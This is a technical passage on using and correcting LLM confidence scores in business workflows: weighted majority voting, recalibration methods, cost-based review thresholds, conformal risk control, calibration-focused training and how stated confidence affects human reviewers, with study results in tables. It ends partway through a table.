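In the 14 combinations Fu and colleagues report for their main comparison, weighting by the average score never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. The large gains and the losses both came from discarding 90% of the runs. The researchers attribute the losses to questions on which the model was confident and wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's four-point loss on HMMT 2025 amounts to about one problem, since the test has only 30.

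The amount of sampling is far beyond what most firms would pay for. GPT-OSS-120B's plain vote used 323 million tokens on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, or about 11 million per problem. An online version of DeepConf reduces this:

1. Generate 16 complete runs and set a minimum score from them.
2. Stop any later run as soon as its score over a stretch of text falls below that minimum.
3. Stop sampling when one answer has 95% of the weight, or at 512 runs.

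With the minimum confidence set to keep the top 10%, the online version used 85% fewer tokens on AIME 2025, and accuracy rose slightly, from 97.1% to 97.9%. The online version still used about 1.6 million tokens per problem.

These results don't carry over to small samples. With ten runs, keeping the top 10% leaves one run, so the filter simply selects the answer with the highest confidence. DeepConf also needs token probabilities for the whole reasoning, which a text-only interface does not provide.

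### Comparisons from 2026

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores on five open reasoning models with 9 to 120 billion parameters, using three mathematics competitions and a set of science olympiad problems. The researchers measured within-question discrimination by calculating an AUROC for each problem. The table summarizes the 20 combinations of model and test. The last score is the researchers' own method.

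| Score | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0–100 | 0.53 | 0.44–0.61 |
| P(True), from token probabilities | 0.57 | 0.44–0.72 |
| DeepConf, final stretch | 0.57 | 0.35–0.76 |
| Prefix consistency | 0.69 | 0.54–0.80 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same problem. DeepConf's result for Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model, was below 0.5 on all four tests, so the model's wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones.

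A vote weighted by these scores therefore gained little over a plain vote and sometimes did worse. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each voting rule needed to reach a given share of the improvement that plain voting eventually achieved. For GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2026, weighting by DeepConf's final-stretch score took 0.72 times as many tokens as plain voting to reach 90% of that improvement, and weighting by P(True) took 1.17 times as many. For Ministral 3 on AIME 2025, DeepConf's score took 1.22 times as many tokens as plain voting to reach 75% of the improvement, and P(True) took 1.93 times as many.

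Weights rarely change a result, for a simple arithmetic reason. With many runs, an answer's total weight is roughly proportional to its share of the runs multiplied by their average weight. Suppose the right answer has 40% of the runs and a single wrong answer has 60%. The right answer wins only if its average weight is more than 1.5 times as high. Stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, so under summed confidence the ratio can hardly exceed 1.25. Even at that ratio, the right answer would need more than 44% of the runs. A softmax with a low *T* or log-odds weights can increase the ratio, but they favor the wrong answer just as strongly when it has the higher confidence.

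Other studies found small gains, mostly on small models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested stated confidence with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on eight classification tasks. With 16 samples per question, weighting answers by a stated confidence score from 0 to 10 beat both an unweighted vote and weighting by three verbal confidence levels. The paper presents this as an illustration and advises checking the method on the intended task before using it.

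*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes a voting method in which each run keeps part of its vote, depending on its confidence, and passes the rest to runs with similar reasoning. With Qwen3-1.7B, this raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 40.7% under a plain majority vote to 42.2%. By construction, the method gives the same answer as the plain vote whenever at least 12 of 16 runs agree, so the whole gain came from questions on which fewer than 12 agreed.

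In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with eight samples per question. On school-level word problems, a plain vote at a sampling temperature of 1 was right 31.6% of the time and DeepConf 33.4%. A plain vote at a temperature of 0.6 was right 41.3% of the time, so lowering the temperature helped this model far more than weighting the votes. When Li and colleagues tried weighting the runs from their own search method, equal weights were the most robust choice.

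Using a model's internal state doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, recorded which of the model's neurons (its internal units) were active in each of 64 runs, and chose the run whose pattern was most like the others. On mathematics and science questions, the best version of this method roughly matched a plain vote. With Qwen3-4B, for example, it scored 85.0% to the vote's 86.7% on two years of AIME problems, and 68.7% to the vote's 68.2% on GPQA.

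The method can also choose among answers that software can't count, such as computer programs. On one programming test with Qwen3-4B, the programs it chose were right 98.2% of the time, compared with an average of 96.0% for a single run. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 89.6%. Software can't count legal memoranda either, but the researchers did not test the method on them.

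Weighting votes with a trained network may work better. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network to predict from a run's sequence of token confidences whether its answer was correct. Votes weighted by these predictions beat plain voting and DeepConf's final-stretch score on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each test, they trained the network on 600 questions with known answers, using 128 runs per question. A firm would need a similar supply of questions with known answers and access to token probabilities.

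A model's training also affects whether its confidence helps in choosing among its answers. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared three training methods. Models trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, or with RLCR, which also rewards calibration, gained little from confidence-weighted voting. Models trained with a reward for a margin in confidence between right and wrong reasoning gained more, although their accuracy on a single run was nearly the same as with GRPO. Developers may therefore have to change how they train models to make confidence more useful for choosing answers.

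Some methods weight votes without a confidence score. In *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026) weight each vote by the length of its reasoning, because longer reasoning is less often correct. They first use unlabelled questions to adjust this relationship to the task. They report that this beats plain voting and existing confidence-based weights across several models and tests.

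### Prefix consistency

Prefix consistency tests a run by making the model finish it again. In the main version, Iwase and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Generate a run and note its answer.
2. Cut the reasoning off after 75% of its tokens.
3. Have the model write the rest again from that point, and note the new answer.
4. If the two answers match, give that answer a weight of 1. If they differ, give each a smaller weight, such as 1/8.
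5. Repeat for every run, and return the answer with the highest total.

The method works if the model reproduces right answers more often than wrong ones, which it did in all 20 combinations. GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers to the science problems and 22% of its wrong ones. The gap was much smaller for an older 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which reproduced 45% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones.

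These rates determine when the method can overturn a majority. Take a question with two possible answers. When the original and new answers differ, they get equal weight and cancel out, so only matching pairs matter. Each answer's total is then proportional to its share of the runs multiplied by the rate at which the model reproduces it. If the model reproduces right answers 66% of the time and wrong answers 22% of the time, the right answer wins in the long run with more than about 25% of the runs, whereas a plain vote requires more than 50%. With the Nemotron rates, it needs about 45%.

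Across the 20 combinations, prefix consistency achieved 99% of the improvement from plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those for the rewritten endings. In the two cases where P(True) needed more tokens than a plain vote, prefix consistency needed about a quarter as many for Ministral 3 and just under half as many for GPT-OSS-120B. It helped little where plain voting was only slightly better than a single answer.

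The method doesn't need token probabilities or a stated confidence figure, but it does need an interface that lets the user cut the model's reasoning short and resume it. It also works less well when the same error recurs in every sample. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 62% of its wrong answers. All the evidence comes from competition problems with short, checkable answers, so it is unknown whether the method helps with questions about drug interactions or indemnity clauses.

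### Questions on which voting does harm

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40% of its runs, a majority vote over 65 runs is right only about 5% of the time. If it answers correctly in 60% of its runs, the same vote is right about 95% of the time. A firm would like to use voting only on the second kind of question, but it can't tell the two kinds apart without knowing the answers.

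In Bahuguna's study of graduate-level science questions, voting made a correct result less likely on most of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% of them for Llama-3-8B, even though Llama's average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. For Qwen, voting over 64 answers lowered the chance of a correct result by 47 percentage points on one question and raised it by 66 on another. Voting did harm most often in chemistry (67% of questions) and least often in biology (37%), though there were only 19 biology questions.

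Bahuguna then calculated that Qwen's accuracy would have been 14 points higher than with a single run if someone who knew the answers had picked the best number of samples to vote over for each question. That figure is too high because he used the same samples to pick the number and to measure the accuracy. He estimates that the achievable gain is 10 to 12 points.

He also tried to capture this gain without knowing the correct answers. Under one rule, he drew eight answers, accepted the most common one if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. For Qwen, this was right 36.8% of the time, against 36.9% for always using 64, so it did not avoid the harm. It did reduce the average number of samples to 40 per question. A similar rule based on token probabilities, averaged over the whole reasoning, also failed to improve accuracy.

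A frontier model's most common answer would be wrong on far fewer questions, but Bahuguna's results give no reason to expect that agreement will identify those questions.

### Comparing a weighted vote with a plain one

A firm can test a weighting rule on the labelled questions it already uses to test the model's confidence. It should draw as many samples per question as it does in daily work and apply both the plain and the weighted vote to those samples. If the rule has a setting such as *T*, the firm has to choose its value using separate questions.

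Only the questions on which the weighted and plain votes differ help to show which is better, and there may be very few. Suppose they differ on six of 500 questions, and the weighted vote is right on four of these and the plain vote on the other two. Weighting has then raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. But if the two rules were equally good, the weighted vote would still win at least four of the six about a third of the time, so this result is weak evidence that weighting helps. The firm can learn more from the same amount of expert work by first running the model on a large set of unlabelled questions, then having experts answer only those on which the votes differ.

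The plain vote is the better choice unless the weighted vote clearly performs better. It has no setting to tune, its result does not depend on the confidence scale, and a reviewer can understand "seven of ten runs gave 30 days" without further explanation.

### When no weighting can help

A rule can select the right answer only if at least one run has produced it. When a model gives the right answer in 5% of its runs, ten runs will all miss it about 60% of the time. Drawing 64 runs reduces this to about 4%, but the right answer will typically have only about three votes.

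Weighting also fails when the wrong answer is common and the model reports high confidence in it. Suppose the wrong answer appears in 70% of the runs with an average weight of 0.9, and the right answer appears in the other 30%. The right answer would need an average weight above 2.1 to win, which is impossible if the weights are probabilities. Log-odds weights have no upper limit, but they help only if the right answer has the higher confidence. If the wrong answer is more common and also has higher confidence, every rule in the first table selects it, unless the firm has checked past answers and found that high confidence goes with lower accuracy.

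When all ten runs agree, there is nothing to choose between, and confidence can only help decide whether a person should check the answer.

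## Correcting the figure and setting a threshold for review

After choosing among the sampled answers, a firm has one answer and one confidence figure for each question, and it has to decide which answers a person should check. It needs to correct the figure before comparing it with a review threshold, because the most confident answer's figure is too high even if the figures for all the sampled answers are right on average.

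### Inflation by selection

Suppose ten sampled answers each have a 70% chance of being right, and the model's reported confidence in them is normally distributed around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the firm picks the answer with the highest figure, that figure averages about 0.85, because the highest of ten such values averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The chosen answer still has only a 70% chance of being right. The highest figure averages 0.78 with three samples and 0.90 with thirty, so sampling more answers increases the overstatement.

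Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their later note, Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, confirms that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect:

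> overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, *κ* is 1.54 for ten candidates, and *h*² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the candidates. In the example all ten answers are equally good, so *h*² is zero and the overstatement is 0.154. If half the variation reflected real differences, the overstatement would be 0.077. Iwase and colleagues found that stated confidence barely separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which suggests that most of the variation is noise.

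A review threshold also selects answers by their confidence figures. Suppose a firm takes one answer per question, each again with a 70% chance of being right, and releases only those with a confidence figure above 0.80. The released answers have an average figure of 0.85, even though the firm didn't choose among samples.

Choosing the answer with the highest confidence may work worst on hard questions. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used a confidence score based on token probabilities and found that, over a whole dataset, correct answers tended to have higher scores. But on problems that the model got right less than 20% of the time, wrong answers had the higher average score, and a long tail of them had extremely high scores. Choosing the highest-scoring answer to such a problem therefore tends to select one of these wrong answers.

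A majority vote can make the confidence figure too low. If five independent runs are each 70% likely to be right on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 84% of the time, so an average figure of 0.70 for the winning answer understates its accuracy. Shared mistakes reduce this advantage, and the firm can't tell by how much without checking answers.

Even if tests show that the model's figures are accurate on single answers, the figure for the selected answer may be wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model predicts past data very accurately, yet the option it rates highest achieves nothing, because choosing it leads to the one region where the model is wrong. The firm should therefore fit its correction to the output of the whole procedure. It runs each labelled question with the same number of samples and the same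 selection rule as in daily work, and uses only the final figure and whether the final answer was right. With 300 questions and ten samples each, the firm generates 3,000 answers but has only 300 such pairs to fit.

### Three ways to recalibrate

*Temperature scaling* converts the figure to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides by a number *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. This *T* is separate from the sampling temperature and the setting in CISC. With *T* = 2, a figure of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The firm chooses the *T* that makes the corrected figures best fit its labelled answers. The method needs the least data because it fits only one number, but it can't move a figure across 0.50. For example, GPT-oss-120B got 12% of the SimpleQA questions right, and no *T* could bring a stated 0.90 down to 0.12.

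*Logistic recalibration* fits two numbers:

> corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × log-odds

Temperature scaling is the special case with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1/*T*. With *a* = −1.1 and *b* = 0.5, a stated confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.50 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.77. Both methods need a cap on the stated confidence, such as 0.999, because a confidence of 1 has infinite log-odds.

*Isotonic recalibration* assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the stated figure rises. Suppose a firm has 50 checked answers at each of four figures:

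| Stated figure | Share right | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.85 | 72% | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 68% | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.90 |

Answers given at 0.90 are less accurate than those given at 0.85, so the method pools the two groups and assigns their combined accuracy to both. It suits stated confidence well because models use only a few round figures, but it needs enough answers at each figure. If 70 answers at 0.99 are all correct, the method corrects 0.99 to exactly 1, although 70 answers without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 4%.

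Wu and colleagues tested how much data isotonic recalibration needs for GPT-oss-120B on SimpleQA, where the model's raw confidence figures had a calibration error of 64%. The error fell to 24% with 10 labelled answers, 14% with 25 and 6% with 50, and was still 6% with 1,000. These are averages over all confidence levels. A firm that wants to release answers at 99% confidence needs to know the error rate among the highest-confidence answers, and 50 labelled answers are too few to measure it.

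None of the three methods can rank a right answer above a wrong one that had a higher figure. Temperature scaling keeps the answers in the same order, as does logistic recalibration if *b* is positive. Isotonic recalibration can change the order only by giving neighbouring answers the same figure. If a reviewer has time to check only the 30 answers with the lowest confidence, recalibration won't help her choose a better set.

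GPT-4o mini's results show how little recalibration can help. Isotonic recalibration cut the model's calibration error on SimpleQA from 89% to 4%. Wu and colleagues also scored how useful the confidence figures were for deciding whether to answer, on a scale where never answering scores zero. That score rose from −3.86 to 0.001. The model got about 9% of the questions right, so a user following the corrected figures would rightly ignore nearly all its answers.

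A correction can improve the ranking only if it uses information beyond the figure. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (2025) predicts which words a speech recognizer is overconfident about and lowers the confidence of only those words, which can change how the words rank. A firm could similarly fit a separate correction for each type of contract, if it has enough labelled answers for each.

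### A threshold from costs

Let *p* be the corrected probability that an answer is right, *R* the cost of a review, *E* the cost of releasing an error, and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the firm releases the answer without review, its expected cost is:

> (1 − *p*) × *E*

If a person reviews it, the firm pays for the review and for the errors the reviewer misses:

> *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *E*

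Releasing is cheaper when the first amount is smaller, which simplifies to (1 − *p*) × *d* × *E* < *R*, or:

> *p* > 1 − *R* / (*dE*)

Suppose a review costs $50 and a released error costs $5,000. The threshold is 0.99 if the reviewer catches every error (*d* = 1) and 0.98 if the reviewer catches half of them (*d* = 0.5).

A weaker reviewer lowers the threshold because each $50 review prevents less harm. The firm's expected costs rise even though the threshold falls. An answer with a 90% chance of being right costs the firm $50 on average if a perfect reviewer checks it, and $300 if the reviewer misses half the errors. If *R* is larger than *dE*, no answer is worth reviewing under the formula, but the firm may need a better reviewer or may need to stop using the model for this task.

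The formula assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a reviewer who catches every error also makes 1% of the right answers wrong, the threshold in the example falls from 0.99 to 0.98. The formula also assumes that *d* is the same for every answer, although a reviewer may look less closely at an answer marked 97%.

The firm should review every answer until it has checked about 300 above the 0.99 threshold and found no errors. By the rule of three, it needs about that many to support the claim that answers above the threshold are right 99% of the time.

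The rule applies to each answer, so some answers can fail it even when the average error rate is low. Suppose a firm releases 900 answers with an error rate of 0.5% and another 100 with an error rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.95%, which looks acceptable. But a perfect reviewer could check the 100 riskier answers for $5,000 and prevent five errors that would cost $25,000 in total.

### Guarantees about the released answers

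Some firms will start from a tolerable error rate instead of costs. Statisticians call it *selective prediction* when a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the aim as answering as many cases as possible while keeping the *selective risk*, the error rate among the answered cases, within a limit.

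A firm could simply pick the lowest threshold at which the error rate in its labelled sample is within the limit. This is another case of picking a winner, since the threshold may have passed by luck. A safer procedure uses an upper bound on the error rate:

1. Before looking at the results, fix a target, such as 5%, and a short list of thresholds.
2. Start with the strictest threshold, and count the released answers and the errors among them.
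3. Calculate the 95% upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, move to the next threshold. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the last threshold that passed.

| Threshold | Released | Errors | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.90 | 320 | 12 | 3.8% | 6.0% |

The firm sets its threshold at 0.95 because at 0.90 the observed error rate is below 5% but its upper confidence bound is not. This procedure guarantees that a firm has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above the target. If even the strictest threshold fails, the firm has no guarantee and releases nothing. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called COIN that also sets thresholds with upper confidence bounds.

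*Conformal risk control* gives a different guarantee, about an average loss. The loss has to be bounded, and it must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. A suitable loss is 1 if an answer is both released and wrong, and 0 otherwise:

1. Set a target for the average loss, such as 2%.
2. For each threshold, count the released errors among *n* labelled cases.
3. Use the lowest threshold at which (errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no higher than the target, there and at every stricter threshold.

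With 499 labelled cases and a target of 2%, the firm can accept nine released errors, because (9 + 1)/(499 + 1) is 2%. The 1 added to the nine errors allows for the possibility that the next case is also an error. This limit guarantees that the next case has at most a 2% chance of being released and wrong, averaged over all the labelled samples the firm might have drawn and all the cases that might come next.

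That average includes the cases sent to a reviewer. If the firm releases only 40% of its answers, a 2% error rate over all cases allows a 5% error rate among the released ones. This version of conformal risk control can't target the error rate among released answers directly, because raising the threshold can increase that rate, for example by removing many right answers and leaving one very confident wrong one.

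Neither method can compensate for a weak model. If a model is right 80% of the time and the firm wants at most 5% errors among released answers, the firm would have to hold back about 16% of the answers even with a perfect confidence score. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) proves a lower bound on abstention that holds for any distribution of cases.

Both guarantees also need the new cases to resemble the labelled ones. Usually the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so a new case could just as well have been in the labelled sample. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes this or a stronger condition for its guarantees. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its thresholds on held-out data,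 but claims no conformal guarantee because the cases may change.

A change in the mix of cases can break the guarantee even if the model stays the same. Suppose a bank releases 500 answers about standard loans, of which 1% are wrong, and 50 about unusual ones, of which 10% are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.8%. If answers about unusual loans grow to half of the total, the rate rises to 5.5%, although the model is as accurate as before on each type. Statisticians can reweight the labelled cases to match a new mix, but only if they know how the mix has changed.

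### Training models to report honest confidence

A developer can also try to make the original figure more accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a training method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and its reward is:

> reward = 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus the squared difference between *q* and that result

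The squared difference is the Brier score of a single answer, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the answer's true probability of being right, *p*. That average reward is *p*², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would lack this second incentive, because a model could deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

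Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Compared with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, RLCR had these effects:

| Measure | Ordinary training | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, same kind of question | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, same kind of question | 0.50 | 0.69 |
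| Calibration error, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other tests | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Unlike recalibration, RLCR training also improved the ranking. But a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and a hospital's questions would be unfamiliar to a model trained on a public dataset. Damani and colleagues also found that the trained model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. With a maths training set, RLCR cut the calibration error on maths problems from 0.26 to 0.10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that RLCR encourages calibration but does not guarantee it, and advises checking the figures on held-out data. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

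It is less clear whether this training helps in choosing among sampled answers. In Damani and colleagues' tests, a vote weighted by the trained model's confidence beat a plain vote. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar advantage for its own method. But *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* found that models trained with RLCR gained little from weighting the vote.

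*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) trains models to follow an accuracy target in the prompt. The user asks for an accuracy of at least *p*, and the model answers or abstains. The training rewards follow the same scoring rule as the answer-or-pass prompt, with a penalty of *p* / (1 − *p*) for a wrong answer, so answering breaks even when the chance of being correct is *p*.

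An earlier attempt with these rewards had failed because the model behaved the same way at every target. He and colleagues traced this to a common training algorithm that compares several replies to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, the division cancels out the size of the penalty, so the model learns the same thing from a penalty of 1 as from one of 9. They removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable.

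With the new method, RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight tests, rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points below the highest target.

The shortfall was concentrated in some tests. He and colleagues measured how far a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets. Over all questions pooled, the shortfall was 0.1 percentage points for their method and 2.5 for RLCR with a threshold applied by software. On SimpleQA-Verified, a version of SimpleQA, it was about 37 points for both methods. The researchers call the rule behind the target "not an empirical guarantee".

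Neither RLCR nor RLEC is ready for a threshold of 0.99. In the comparison by He and colleagues, the RLCR model reported confidence only in steps of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.99 would release only answers marked 1.0. They trained RLEC on targets up to 0.90 and tested it up to 0.95.

### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

Most firms can't retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used the prompt to ask for a confidence figure, announce a scoring scheme (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know"), and list five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above 70%.

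On PopQA, a set of factual questions that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-5 mini originally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. When the researchers made it guess on the questions it had declined, they found that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

All three elements contributed. Without the payoffs, the model answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. Without the request for a confidence figure, it became too cautious and answered only 25%.

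Software can do a similar job by applying a threshold to stated confidence. When Zong and colleagues set the threshold to release the same share of answers as I-CALM, the error rates among the released answers were:

| Model | I-CALM | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 35.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The threshold did better for GPT-5 mini, and I-CALM did better for the other two models, though the difference for Gemini is within the margin of error. A firm has to test both methods on its own model.

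A firm can't just write its costs into the prompt, because the model doesn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. In one version of the prompt, GPT-5 mini got 41.8% of its answers wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have stopped it from answering unless it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate barely changed, at 42.5%. Raising the payoff for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 made abstaining worth more than a right answer, but the model still answered some questions and got 28.5% of those wrong.

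### When to repeat the test

The correction and the threshold belong to one procedure on one mix of cases. A firm should repeat the test when it changes any of these:

- the model or its version, including a new setting for how long it reasons
- the prompt, or the documents the software adds to it
- the number of samples, the sampling temperature or the selection rule
- the kinds of case it handles, such as a new type of client or contract

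A change in the cost of reviews or errors, or in how many errors reviewers catch, needs only a new threshold.

A provider may update a model without notice and keep the same name. The firm can watch for such updates by tracking the share of answers above the threshold, which requires no labels. If that share jumps from 60% to 80% in a week, either the model or the cases have changed, and the firm should go back to reviewing every answer until it knows which.

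A stable share doesn't prove that accuracy is stable, so someone also has to check a random sample of the released answers. If people review only the answers below the threshold, the firm never learns how many errors it releases. A firm that releases 2,000 answers a month and checks 5% of them checks 100. It would need three months without an error to support a claim that at most 1% of its released answers are wrong. That is too slow to catch a sudden change, so the firm should check more answers after every update.

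Repeating the test costs less than running it the first time, because the firm can reuse the questions and the experts' answers with the new version. But if the firm tries twenty prompts on those questions and keeps the best, that prompt's measured accuracy will be too high, for the same reason that the highest of ten confidence figures is too high. The firm should set aside some labelled questions only for testing the final choice.

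## What a human reviewer does with the figure

Software can use a confidence figure to decide which answers reach a reviewer, and the figure can also influence the reviewer who sees it. A firm can prevent that influence by sorting answers with the figure and then hiding it from the reviewer. AUROC and the error rate at a threshold measure only how well the figure sorts answers, so measuring its influence on reviewers requires experiments with people.

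### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The review threshold releases 700 answers, of which 21 are wrong, and sends the other 300, with 79 errors, to a reviewer. If she catches 60% of those errors, she misses about 32. About 53 wrong answers then go into use, including the 21 that nobody reviewed.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Missed in review | Released without review | Wrong answers in use |
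|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79 | 21 | 100 |
| 30% | 55 | 21 | 76 |
| 60% | 32 | 21 | 53 |
| 80% | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| 100% | 0 | 21 | 21 |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in reviewer accuracy removes about eight errors, but even a perfect reviewer leaves 21. A careless reviewer can also add errors. If she changes 5% of the 221 right answers in the review pile to wrong ones, the total number of errors rises from 53 to 64.

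If she read all 1,000 answers and still caught 60% of the errors, only 40 would remain. But she would have more than three times as much to read, and if that lowered her catch rate below about 47%, more errors would remain than with the threshold.

### What readers infer from the wording

Without a figure, a reviewer has to judge an answer by its text, and people do this badly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities. The table gives the AUROC of both for correctness:

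| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. In a second experiment, longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the reply contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

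Those phrases had a strong effect. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The models are old and the 301 participants were mostly not experts, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a bank or a hospital. But people found longer explanations more convincing even though they were no more informative, which is a warning to any firm that gives its reviewers the model's full reasoning.

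In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt on 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the internet. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

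| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Kim and colleagues attached the phrases at random, so the phrases contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

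A warning that appears at random also makes people reject right answers. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, the phrase raised the share of correct responses from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. With those figures, the phrase does more good than harm only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong, which is the error rate in the review pile above. It would do net harm among the released answers, where 3% are wrong. A warning is worth showing there only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

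Firms that report confidence in words also have to choose the words carefully. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by various phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance. The larger gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" is less likely to be due to chance, although few firms would expect reviewers to treat those two phrases differently.

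### When the displayed figure is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied whether the displayed confidence was accurate. They asked 126 people which of three cities a photograph showed. Each participant chose a city, saw an AI suggestion with a percentage confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

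| Average displayed confidence | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy after seeing it | Participants who noticed the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points | – |
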